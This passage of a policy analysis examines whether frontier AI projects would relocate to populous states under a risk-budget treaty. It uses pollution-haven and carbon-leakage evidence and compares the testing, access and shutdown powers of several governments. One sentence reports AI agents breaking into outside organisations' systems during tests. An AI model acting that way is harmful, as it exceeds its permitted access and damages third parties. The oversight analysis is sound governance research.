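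We can learn little from averages over hundreds of industries about what happens when one government suddenly makes a rule much stricter. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied such a case in the recycling of lead-acid batteries, the kind used in most cars. In January 2009, the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

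Lead levels fell by 44 percent near the American plants that had exceeded the new limit, compared with places already below it. By the end of 2014, only ten of the fifteen recycling plants operating in 2007 were still open. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were steady from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 percent from 2008 to 2013, compared with 62 percent in the previous five years. Value added in similar Mexican industries fell slightly after 2008.

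The study then compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5 percent. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer patients, the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8 percent. Private hospitals and other public hospitals had no significant increase.

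This is strong evidence of a pollution haven effect, and the costs that caused it weren't enormous. Tanaka and colleagues quote an estimate of a combined $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants to meet the new limit, or less than $700,000 each. The cost was presumably higher at old plants, which may be why some closed.

Batteries may be unusual, however. Recyclers have high pollution control costs compared with most industries, yet used batteries and recovered lead are fairly easy to transport. Mexico also had at least eleven recycling plants before the American rule changed, so exporters didn't have to wait for plants to be built. They also had few countries to choose from, because the United States has not ratified the main treaty on trade in hazardous waste and has separate agreements only with Canada and Mexico. The study therefore can't show whether recyclers would have gone to an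 even laxer country if they could.

### Leakage from carbon markets

A carbon market resembles a risk budget more closely than an air quality standard does. A government caps the total emissions from the companies it covers, and those companies must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Economists call the displacement leakage. It is the rise in emissions outside the regulated area as a percentage of the cut inside it:

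$$L = 100\times\frac{\text{rise in emissions outside}}{\text{cut in emissions inside}}.$$

If Europe cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tonnes as a result, leakage is 27 percent. If leakage exceeds 100 percent, the policy increases global emissions. Leakage can also be negative, for example if cleaner technology developed in Europe spreads to other countries.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable figures, predicted leakage ranges from -8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. It falls by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions under the cap. In one model, the leakage that European cuts cause through industrial competition falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins in.

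Observational studies of what companies have actually done have rather different results. Chen and colleagues pooled these studies and found that carbon markets had no significant effect on international trade in goods or on emissions that companies moved between their own branches. They did find a clear effect on investment, with companies covered by a carbon market investing more in places without one. In China's regional trial markets, this happened within three or four years, at an average carbon price of only about $5 a tonne. But the pooled estimate comes from just four studies and uses measures such as the number of new subsidiaries, which can't be converted directly into tonnes of carbon.

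One of the studies that found no movement had unusually good data. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used companies' own reports of their emissions by region from 2007 to 2014. The data cover 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned plants in the European Union's carbon market. Multinationals already operate abroad, so they should find it easier than most companies to shift production. If the regulated ones had done so, the European share of their emissions should have fallen relative to that of the other companies. It didn't, even among manufacturers in the sectors the European Commission considered most at risk of leakage.

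The results rule out leakage above 14 percent within these companies. They can't rule out losses to foreign competitors, because emissions from a rival's new factory don't appear in a European company's reports. The carbon price also averaged only about €10 a tonne, and governments gave exposed industries many free allowances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices".

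That finding is compatible with the evidence on investment, since a company that opens a foreign subsidiary this year may not move much production there for several years. Studies of Italian and German companies found that the European carbon market led to some extra foreign investment, but in Germany it came mainly from a small group of less capital-intensive companies, which are probably easier to move. Most models leave out this kind of leakage because capital can't move between countries in them.

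Electricity is an exception to the idea that industries with expensive plants stay where they are. California and a group of north-eastern American states cap emissions from power generation, but their utilities can buy electricity from neighbouring states. In one model, leakage from California's market is 45 percent. Observational studies of the north-eastern market find that power plants outside it generated more electricity, although the size of the increase is uncertain. No power plant had to move because customers bought from existing plants across the border, much as American companies sent their batteries to existing plants in Mexico.

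### Why leakage estimates range from 3 to 27 percent

The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimates a much lower median leakage rate of 3 percent. It covers 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors from 2000 to 2020, with a separate rate for each combination of country and sector. The mean is 14 percent, because rates are much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

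Comparing the two means reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 13. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the studies count different things. The OECD paper includes only leakage through trade in manufactured goods. Some models also include leakage through energy prices. When Europe burns less coal, coal becomes cheaper and other countries may burn more. The OECD paper also estimates the effects of policies that governments have adopted, including subsidies for clean technology, which tend to reduce the carbon intensity of imports. The models in the review cover only carbon markets, and modellers can assume stricter policies than any government has tried.

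Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* by Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, roughly estimates that trade offset about 13 percent of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants, which is close to that mean.

| Study | What it measures | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Predictions from 25 modelling studies | Mean 27 percent, range -8 to 90 |
| *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* | Trade in manufactured goods | Median 3 percent, mean 14 |
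| Teusch and colleagues | Trade in cement and steel | About 13 percent |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Shifts within multinationals | None found, at most 14 percent |

The median is a poor guide to AI because it describes a typical combination of country and industry. Frontier development is a single industry with unusual costs, and it could be one of the exceptions, as battery recycling was.

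### How far the evidence applies to AI

Ederington and colleagues think their reasoning applies to any change in regulation, but they tested it only on pollution control and suggested that others examine health, safety and labour rules. Applying it to AI oversight is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. Its accuracy depends on how much compliance costs a developer, how easily the developer can move, and how much regulation differs between places.

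Ordinary oversight would probably cost a developer proportionally about as little as pollution control costs most manufacturers. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, adding three months to the approval process reduces the value of an American data centre by a little under 2 percent. If strict oversight meant only such delays and some extra paperwork, few developers would choose a country for its lax regulator. But a strict regulator could also forbid a training run, and a developer would gain far more by avoiding that than by avoiding a few months' delay.

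A shortage of risk units is more like a ban than a carbon price. A European company that ran short of carbon allowances could buy more for about €10 a tonne. If states can't trade risk units, a developer that runs short can't buy India's unused units at any price. The finding that small differences in carbon prices moved little production is therefore weak evidence that developers would stay at home.

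Frontier AI is hard to classify by mobility. Its product can be sent by cable at almost no cost, which makes it more mobile than cement or even batteries. But data centres are very expensive, and the skilled staff tend to live near each other. The cost of buildings was the best predictor of immobility in American manufacturing, so existing AI operations should be hard to move, even apart from the legal barriers to relocating a developer.

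The carbon studies suggest that companies redirect new investment before they move existing production, and the battery and electricity cases suggest that activity can move quickly once there is capacity across the border. If AI followed the same pattern, development would move slowly at first and then much faster. If developers build several frontier-size sites in India, perhaps at first to serve Indian customers, they could move the next training run there without building a new data centre.

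The evidence on how the size of the regulatory gap affects relocation is less consistent. Mexico's limit for lead was ten times as high as the American one, and production moved quickly. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), reports that forward-looking studies project more leakage as carbon prices rise and governments give away fewer allowances. Yet in the models that Chen and colleagues compare, a higher carbon price is associated with very slightly lower leakage. They suggest that a high price may also push companies towards cleaner production, and in many models the price is a result of the other assumptions. A larger gap presumably attracts more industry, other things being equal, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much.

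For AI, two gaps matter. The gap in available units would be very large, as in the worked example. The gap in oversight depends on what governments can and will enforce, which is harder to measure than a limit on lead. The oversight gap would also have to last, because, as Ederington and colleagues point out, companies have little reason to relocate if they expect the other country to catch up. A developer that plans to open an Indian site in 2030 should care how strict Indian regulators will be then and for years afterwards.

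On this evidence, the AI equivalent of the pollution haven effect is quite likely. Some developers choosing between two suitable countries would pick the one with weaker oversight. The equivalent of the pollution haven hypothesis is much less likely, because available units, electricity, chips and American permission would usually matter more than the quality of the regulator. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer that moves to India for its units comes under Indian oversight whether or not it wanted a different regulator.

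### Who bears the harm

Lead from a Mexican recycling plant harms the people who live near it, but an AI catastrophe could harm people anywhere. The study found the lead's damage by comparing neighbourhoods a few miles apart. This difference in reach matters less for predicting where companies go than how carefully governments regulate. Copeland and Taylor later extended their model to pollution that crosses borders, and according to Taylor, its predictions about trade did not change.

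A government has a strong reason to limit pollution that harms its own voters, but a weaker one to limit a danger that falls mostly on foreigners. Suppose a project gives its host state $i$ a net gain of $b$, has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and would then do worldwide harm of $D$, spread evenly over the world's people. A government that counts only the harm to its own residents will accept the project if

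$$b>\frac{P_i}{P}\,pD.$$

India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so its government would accept a project even if the expected harm to the world was more than five times India's gain. The figure is about 24 times for the United States, about 34 for Nigeria, and more than 700 for the Emirates.

These figures partly support dividing the budget by population. Residents of the states with the largest shares would suffer most of the harm, so moving a project from the United States to India puts it under a government with more of its own people at risk. But poorer countries may accept more danger in return for income, which is why the South has weaker rules in the original pollution haven model. This willingness could outweigh the difference in population.

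Local harm is also easier to notice. Reports and press coverage made Mexicans more aware of the danger from battery recycling, and a stricter rule for the plants took effect in January 2015, six years after the American one. The increase in low birthweight had become slightly smaller by then, perhaps partly because of public pressure. An unsafe AI project might give its neighbours nothing to complain about until it caused a catastrophe, so a host government could go much longer without pressure to correct a weak rule.

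### Hosts with a limit of their own

A classic pollution haven attracts industry because its rules are weaker. Mexico limited the concentration of lead in the air but didn't set a national cap on how many batteries its plants could recycle. Under an agreement on risk shares, India would be subject to the same world budget and formula as the United States. It would have room for frontier AI development even if its oversight were excellent, and it would have to stop once it had used up its share.

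If every state signed, projects would have no unregulated area to leak into. The carbon models suggest that this matters a great deal, since Chinese participation nearly eliminates one kind of leakage from Europe. But in those models China has to reduce its emissions when it joins. India would have nothing to reduce when it joined the risk agreement, so it could accept eleven 15-unit projects before its limit blocked a twelfth.

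## How well the candidate host states could oversee developers

An agreement on risk shares could limit India to eleven frontier projects, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone in India could oversee them. That depends on whether India's government has the legal power, technical ability and willingness to inspect, restrict or stop them.

### Four parts of oversight

A government's oversight is hard to judge as a whole, but an outsider can check four parts of it. The first and most visible is a binding law on frontier models, as opposed to guidelines or voluntary promises. The second is a body that can test the models, with enough specialists and computing power to find dangers that the developer missed or hid. The third is a legal right for inspectors to examine the model, the training logs and the building without asking permission. The fourth is someone in government who has the power to stop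 a project and is willing to use it.

A weakness in one part can waste strength in another. For a project that has become dangerous, let $a$ be the chance that inspectors get to examine it in time, $t$ the chance that their tests then reveal the danger, and $s$ the chance that the government then stops it. The chance that oversight works is

$$a \times t \times s.$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, it is 10 percent. Perfect testers would raise it to 20 percent, while a government three times as likely to act would raise it to 30. A binding law has no term of its own because it works through the others, mainly by giving inspectors access and officials the power to act. (It may also make developers more careful before any inspector arrives, which the formula ignores.)

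### India's guidelines and planned law

India has no binding law on frontier models. Its current policy comes from a committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed in July 2025. The committee's report, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), concludes that India doesn't need a separate AI law at this stage. It recommends that existing regulators govern the uses of AI in their own sectors and that voluntary measures address new risks, although some of these measures could become mandatory later. One of the report's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

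A frontier project that relocated to India would have no obvious regulator. India's securities regulator recently told investment advisers to disclose their use of AI to clients, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, and the telecoms regulator has proposed that phone companies report serious AI failures. A training run falls under neither regulator's sector.

The guidelines also recommend that India assess AI risks from "empirical evidence of harm". That is sensible for deepfakes, which have already hurt many people, but evidence of harm from an unprecedented catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

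The Indian government knows about some of these weaknesses. Its AI governance guidelines mention regulators' limited capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for new technologies. An official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says the voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

In October 2026 the government changed course when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the responsible minister, promised a consultation paper on a new AI law within a month. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* calls the paper the first formal step towards a statute. The consultation will cover who should regulate AI and who should answer for the harm it causes. However, ministry officials still seem to prefer sector regulators, and they expect industry to do much of the implementation.

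India may regulate the most capable models separately. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* cites officials who said developers might have to test such models in a controlled environment before release and limit who can use certain functions. The rules could also cover incident reports and ways to stop an AI agent that behaves unsafely.

Most of these ideas concern release or use by customers. But developers can train, test and internally use a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. If the new law required vetting only before release, India's inspectors might first see a model after most of the risk charged to India's share had arisen.

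Reports differ on when the law might come. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cites unnamed sources who said that the draft was in its final stages and that the government might introduce it in the Budget Session, which usually begins around the end of January. But NDTV reports that the consultation paper is still being vetted internally, and that other ministries and the public will comment before the government starts drafting legislation. The slower account seems more plausible, because a 60-day public consultation would run into February even if it began in December.

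Indian experts disagree about whether the delay matters. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India's caution has repeatedly made it late to regulate technology, and that it needs a robust AI law soon. Kazim Rizvi, who runs a policy think tank, thinks India is right to wait while sector regulators learn from the problems they see. His argument is stronger for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes are frequent and mostly correctable, than for frontier development.

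### Testing, access and the power to stop a project in India

India announced an AI safety institute almost two years ago but has barely started to build it. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the January 2025 plan, in which universities and companies would take on projects for a central hub. In mid-2026 the government was still looking for someone to run the institute, and the job advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), lists finalising its "scope of work" among the director's duties. A second advertisement, IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), had a September deadline and was for someone to help with the institute's "establishment and build-out". The foreword to the guidelines refers to the institute as if it already existed, while NDTV describes a safety institute as something the government is considering.

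The government doesn't appear to have published the institute's staff numbers or budget. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that has spent money much more slowly than planned. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the mission has about 103 billion rupees for five years but spent 0.19 billion in 2024–25. The government cut the 2025–26 budget from 20 billion to 8 billion and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. If the mission spends both amounts in full, it will have used about 18 percent of its money in three years.

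Rudra Chaudhuri, a policy researcher, argues in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that no Indian body, public or private, works solely on independently testing the models released to Indian users. He wants a national safety institute to have the standing of India's Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1948, or its space agency, founded in 1969. Both show that India can build strong technical organisations, but they were set up to develop a technology, while a safety institute must sometimes tell a developer to stop.

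India also has no right of access to frontier models. In July 2026, the ministry's most senior official said India was talking to the United States about access to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use an advanced model to help secure important software. India wanted to test its own infrastructure with the model, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The official thought existing models could do 60 to 70 percent of the job. For the rest, India needed the cooperation of an American company and, apparently, the American government.

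A real relocation would improve India's access to the model, because the weights would be in the country and Parliament could give inspectors the right to examine them. Until Parliament does so, the most useful rule may be a 2022 requirement that companies and data centres report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national response agency. A developer would presumably have to report the theft of its weights under that rule, but not a worrying result in its own safety tests.

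India also lacks the power to stop a project. Officials told NDTV that the American government had restricted AI models by executive action, but that India would need legislation first. An Indian government that wanted to halt a training run could probably find another legal basis, such as building permits or the electricity supply. The developer would then go to court, and the run might finish before the court ruled.

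It is unclear whether India's government would want to stop a project. Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, reports that the government sees no reason to slow the country's AI efforts and wants to concentrate on applications and models that suit people's needs. India has no independent regulator able to investigate AI incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an Indian AI testing company, told Shinde that frontier AI needs one.

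### Indonesia, Nigeria and the two hubs

In 2025, Indonesia and Nigeria had no binding law on frontier models. Indonesia relied on a 2023 ethics circular from its communications ministry and was consulting on a national AI roadmap. Nigeria had a draft national strategy and a digital economy bill that would give regulators some authority over AI. Either government may have gone further since, but it would have started with little expertise in testing frontier models.

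India was not among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testers set up in 2024 to share methods and run tests together. The only African founding member was Kenya, which has far too few people to host a project in the worked example.

All three populous states have acted against foreign technology companies. India banned TikTok in 2020, Nigeria suspended Twitter in 2021, and Indonesia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026. These orders cut off the public's access to a service, which is much easier than stopping work inside a data centre. The governments also had less to lose, because the companies hadn't built anything in those countries on the scale of a frontier site.

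Singapore is better prepared to oversee AI developers than any of the candidate states. In 2024 it named a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. It also helped to found the international network of such institutes and has led some of the network's joint tests. But in 2025 its guidance for developers of AI models was still voluntary.

The United Arab Emirates has had a minister for AI since 2017, and its government can act quickly when it wants to. But it would often be regulating its own business partners. G42, the company that will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, has close ties to the ruling family. If a safety test there went badly, the officials deciding whether to shut the project down would know that the ruling family's money was at stake.

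### Oversight in the United States, Europe and Britain

The United States has no binding federal law on frontier models. It has a capable testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to CSIS, a June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. The White House's September accord with leading AI companies is also voluntary. Developers could apparently withdraw from these arrangements.

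California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety protocol, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Reports are due within 72 hours in New York and typically within 15 days in the other two states, but within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only Illinois requires developers to hire outside evaluators. California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the three states' laws includes that requirement.

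The California and New York laws also cover few models. They apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three such models. The true number is probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

State AI laws might not last, either. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House wants Congress to replace them with a light national framework. If the White House succeeds, a developer moving from California to India would leave behind even less oversight than it would today.

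The president can act quickly without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the federal government used export controls to block people who weren't American citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It later lifted the restrictions, and access began to return in July. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, but it showed that a government hostile to regulation will still intervene if a model alarms it enough.

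The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. By the same May 2026 count, about eighteen models exceed that threshold, six times as many as exceed the American one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, examining models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines.

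Those powers mostly concern models that developers offer in Europe. If a company trained a model elsewhere and used it only for its own research, the Commission might have no legal grounds to act against it. No member of the European Union has enough risk units to host a project alone, so Europe's regulators would have few projects on their territory to inspect.

Britain has excellent testers but weak legal powers over developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how its government set up a safety institute in 2023 but chose not to regulate frontier development. The next government promised to regulate it but had not done so by mid-2025. Chaudhuri thinks the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is probably the most capable in the world. It has tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company is British. A government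 can therefore get good access by being useful to developers, at least while they are willing to cooperate.

| Government | Binding law on frontier models | Body able to test them | Legal access | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | None, but one is planned | Still being set up | None specific to AI | Needs a new law, officials say |
| Indonesia (2025) | None | Not in the founding network | None specific to AI | Has blocked online services |
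| Nigeria (2025) | None | Not in the founding network | None specific to AI | Has suspended an online service |
| United Arab Emirates (2025) | None | Not in the founding network | None specific to AI | Strong in practice, but with a conflict of interest |
| Singapore (2025) | None | Yes | Voluntary | None specific to AI |
| United States, federal | None | Yes | Voluntary agreements | Export controls and emergency powers |
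| California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Required outside evaluators in Illinois only | Published protocols and incident reports | No shutdown requirement |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models on its market | Can order a model off its market |
| Britain (law as of 2025) | None | Yes, probably the best | Voluntary agreements | None specific to AI |

### Whether moving to a populous state weakens oversight

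The worry about relocation depends on oversight being stronger in the United States than in the populous state a developer moves to. For testing, it clearly is at the moment. The people who know how to examine a frontier model work mainly for developers and a few governments, and the American and British institutes have built relationships with developers that give them access to models before release. India has nothing comparable, and Indonesia and Nigeria had even less to build on in 2025.

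Poorer countries have also had little part in writing the rules. CSIS finds that American states, the European Union and the leading companies have developed similar approaches because many of the same experts advised all of them. It notes that the Global South was conspicuously absent. An Indian regulator could copy the resulting laws quickly, but would take much longer to acquire the experience of the people who wrote them.

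The gap in binding law is narrower. Neither the United States nor India has a national frontier AI law, so a developer moving from California to India would lose the supervision of California, which mainly asks developers to publish their plans and report accidents. If the developer kept its headquarters and customers in California, it would probably still have to comply with that state's law. It would also remain subject to European law if it sold its model in Europe.

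American oversight has also failed to prevent serious accidents. According to NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had some of the best safety staff in the world and agreements with a federal testing body. India has no equivalent body, but that probably would not have changed the outcome.

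A defender of the American system could reply that these incidents show its oversight was inadequate but don't show that weaker oversight would be equally good. A defender could also point out that the public found out about the incidents, and that the companies might have been less open in a country with fewer journalists and experts watching them. This second argument has some merit, but it is weaker because the American companies would have much the same critics if they worked in India.

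The formula helps explain why better testers may matter less than they appear to. If the American government would almost never stop a leading developer for safety reasons, then $s$ is close to zero, and even excellent tests prevent few disasters through government action. The tests would then be useful mainly when the developer wants to fix the problems they reveal.

Timing makes the comparison less certain. A developer that starts now could have whole projects running in India around 2030, and Britain built its institute in less than three years. If India passed a strong law in 2027 and staffed its institute well, it might have better legal powers than the United States by the time the first project started. That looks optimistic so far, because India's institute had no director sixteen months after the government announced it.

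A move to India today would probably weaken oversight, mostly because India has fewer testers and less access to developers. Because current oversight is already patchy, the decline would be much smaller than after a move from the European Union. The assumption that relocation weakens oversight seems safer for Indonesia and Nigeria, although the evidence is older. It would be wrong for a populous state that prepared seriously before the first project arrived.

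### The host's bargaining position

A government with good laws and testers may still hesitate to use them against a developer it wants to keep. How much it can demand depends on the developer's alternatives, which change once the developer has built its site.

Suppose the host's oversight costs the developer an amount $C$ in delays, staff and lost opportunities. In the earlier notation, the project is worth $V$, moving costs $M$, delay costs $D$, and the home government blocks the move with probability $q$. If the developer pays $C$ only when the move succeeds, and has no better option at home, it will agree to move as long as

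$$C < V-D-\frac{M}{1-q}.$$

With the same invented figures ($20 billion, $3 billion, $8 billion and one in four), the limit is $8 billion. Once the developer has spent the $3 billion and the danger of a block has passed, the project is worth $12 billion to it, so it would accept oversight costing anything less than that rather than give up.

The host can therefore demand 50% more after construction than before. Researchers who study foreign investment call this an obsolescing bargain, because the terms that attracted the investor become obsolete once it can no longer leave cheaply. To protect themselves, mining and oil companies often ask governments for contracts that freeze the rules for decades. A frontier developer would probably ask for the same. If India agreed, it could not tighten its oversight when it most needed to, as it learned more about the risks.

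The host's advantage would also fade, because most of a developer's investment is in chips that go out of date within a few years. Although the building can't move, the developer can install its next generation of chips in another country, so India would have to persuade it to stay with each new generation.

India could set strict conditions for the first few projects, because it is the only one of the three populous candidates likely to have a suitable site by about 2030. In the worked example, it also has 11 of the 21 places available in states other than China and the United States. It would lose some of this advantage when Indonesia, or another state with spare units, opened a large enough data centre. Only three American projects need a place, so if enough states had suitable sites, developers would have plenty of choice. The hosts would then be in a weak position, and some might be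 tempted to lower their standards.

India also has a valuable market, so a developer that ignored an Indian inspector could lose its Indian customers as well as its site. Officials told NDTV that any company operating in India will have to follow Indian law. Nigeria's market is worth much less, and a single project would matter far more to its economy. A lawyer quoted by NDTV put the investment commitments announced at India's 2026 AI summit at more than $250 billion. The $38 billion planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is roughly 15 percent of that total, but more than a tenth of everything Nigeria produces in a year. Much of the money would go on imported chips, but a Nigerian minister would still hesitate to close a project of that size.

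The developer's home government would also take part in the bargaining. If India stopped an American project, the US government could add India to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips, which would harm every other data centre in India. Indian officials might reasonably fear that even an honest safety decision would look like an attempt to seize control of American technology.

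Safety would also compete with the host's other demands. If India used $6 billion of the developer's $8 billion limit on taxes and jobs for Indian engineers, it would have less than $2 billion left for inspections and delays. A finance minister would probably prefer the taxes. An Indian government that cared about oversight would do best to specify in the original permit what rights inspectors have and when they can stop the project. The developer could then include these terms in its costs before it moved, and neither it nor Washington could later call them a broken promise.

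## Whether relocation would raise the world's total risk, and which rules could prevent it

The case against letting developers use other countries' unused shares has three premises. First, spare shares let projects go ahead that would otherwise stop or become safer. Second, weak oversight in the host state makes a project's true risk higher than its assessed risk. Third, governments lower their standards to attract projects. If the first premise is true, relocation would raise the world's total risk even if the other two are false. The third matters only if weak oversight makes projects more dangerous, as the second claims.

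### The totals in the worked example

In the worked example, five American projects of 15 units each have to fit into an American share of 42 units. If three of them move to India, all five go ahead and the charged total stays at 75. If they can't move, three might stop, which would lower the total to 30. Or the developers might cut every project to 8 units and keep all five at home, for a total of 40.

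| What happens to the five projects | Charged total, units | True total if risk in India is 1.5 times the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Three stop | 30 | 30 |
| All five stay and become safer | 40 | 40 |
| One moves, four become safer | 57 | 64.5 |
| Two move, three become slightly safer | 72 | 87 |
| Three move | 75 | 97.5 |

The factor of 1.5 is invented. If the budget were a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, 40 units would be a 1 in 2,500 chance and 97.5 units about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

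In this example, relocation raises risk from 40 units to 97.5. Of the 57.5 units added, 35 come from projects that are larger or riskier than they would have been at home, and 22.5 come from weaker oversight, which is what critics of relocation mostly worry about. Oversight in India would have to raise true risk to about 1.8 times the charge before it added more than the larger or riskier projects did.

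The United States cuts its risk by 45 units and India's rises by 45, so leakage, as economists use the term for carbon, is 100 percent. The mean in the carbon models is 27 percent. At a factor of 1.5, leakage is 150 percent, and the world would face more risk than before the agreement, when all five projects were in the United States and created 75 units.

### Whether filling an unused share does harm

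An obvious reply to the first premise is that the budget already permits the five projects, since governments agreed to accept 1,000 units of risk and the projects use 75. If Indian companies had started three projects of their own, nobody could have objected to India using its share, and it's hard to see why the same projects would be excessive with an American developer.

This seems correct as a defence of India's rights under the treaty, but the premise is about total risk, which does rise. A budget is the most risk that governments will tolerate, and the risk below that limit is still real. Negotiators who expected most shares to stay unused may also have agreed to a bigger budget than they would have otherwise. In that case, relocation uses up a safety margin they were counting on.

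Relocation also removes a reason to be careful. A developer competing for 42 American units has a strong motive to cut its project's risk from 15 units to 8, because the project may not go ahead otherwise. In India, which has 178 units and no projects, the developer gains nothing by making the same cut.

Negotiators could keep the national shares and add a separate ceiling on the world's charged total. Cutting the budget would work less well, because it would also shrink the American share and put developers under more pressure to leave. A ceiling of 60 units would allow two projects in the United States and two in India, and governments could raise it as they learned more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) studies "relaxation conditions", the circumstances in which signatories would loosen or end their limits, and grades possible conditions against a list of criteria.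 A low ceiling would need a fair way to decide who goes first, or developers would rush to start before it filled up.

A limit on each project might work better. If no project anywhere could exceed 8 units, all five would fit in the United States, the total would be 40, and the developers would have no reason to move. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly proposes that developers avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could cap a new model's training compute at some multiple of the compute behind the largest model known to be safe. But a limit per project wouldn't limit the number of projects, and India alone could host 22 of 8 units each.

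### When true risk exceeds assessed risk

An assessor has to count a project's risk against a state's share before the project starts, and so has to assume that the developer will guard the weights, run the tests and stop if the results are bad, as it promised. Inspectors give the developer one reason to keep those promises. Without them, a developer in a hurry may skip a test, which would make the project riskier than the assessor recorded.

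Let $h$ be the ratio of true to assessed risk in the United States and $m$ the same ratio in India. After three projects have moved, the world's true total is

$$T = 30h + 45m.$$

With $h=1$ and $m=1.5$, this gives the 97.5 units in the table. Because so little of the 1,000-unit budget is in use, the total would exceed it only if $m$ were greater than about 22, which would require extremely bad oversight.

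If states used every unit, any factor above 1 would breach the world's risk budget. In an intermediate case, all eleven states with enough people host as many 15-unit projects as they have room for, which makes 34 projects, two of them American. If the other 32 all have the same factor, the world exceeds its budget once that factor passes 2.02. A regulator that is half as good as it should be is therefore a modest problem with three relocated projects but a serious one with 32.

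Nobody has measured $h$ or $m$, and it would be wrong to assume that $h$ is 1, because American oversight is patchy too. If $h$ is 1.3 and $m$ is 1.5, the total after the move is 106.5 units. The same five projects would have created 97.5 units at home, so worse oversight adds only 9. The second premise depends on the gap between the two governments, which is currently wider for testing than for binding law.

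A developer might also follow the same procedures wherever it works, since it keeps the same engineers and has the same reputation to protect. That would bring the two factors closer together. This possibility is least reassuring where procedures are expensive and outsiders can't see whether the developer follows them.

### A common assessor

One way to narrow the gap between true and assessed risk is to have someone other than the host government assess projects, since a host can fit more projects into its share by understating their risk. If a lenient Indian assessor rated each project at 10 units instead of 15, India would have room for 17 projects instead of 11.

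*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for an international assessor. It compares nine areas of AI policy by asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could exploit differences in the rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether systems need to work together. It finds that international rules would bring strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring and the supervision of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution and data privacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that body could employ the assessors.

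Anderljung and colleagues say outside examiners should have experience with the most advanced models, because finding out what a model can do is partly an art. Examiners also need enough access, money and time, since a shallow review can create false confidence, and they must be able to report to a regulator. Developers could use small-scale experiments to predict a new model's capabilities before training it, and the assessor could base the first charge on those predictions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter reassessment about every three months after release. A treaty could require the same for models used internally, so that a project's charge would rise if its developer stopped taking precautions.

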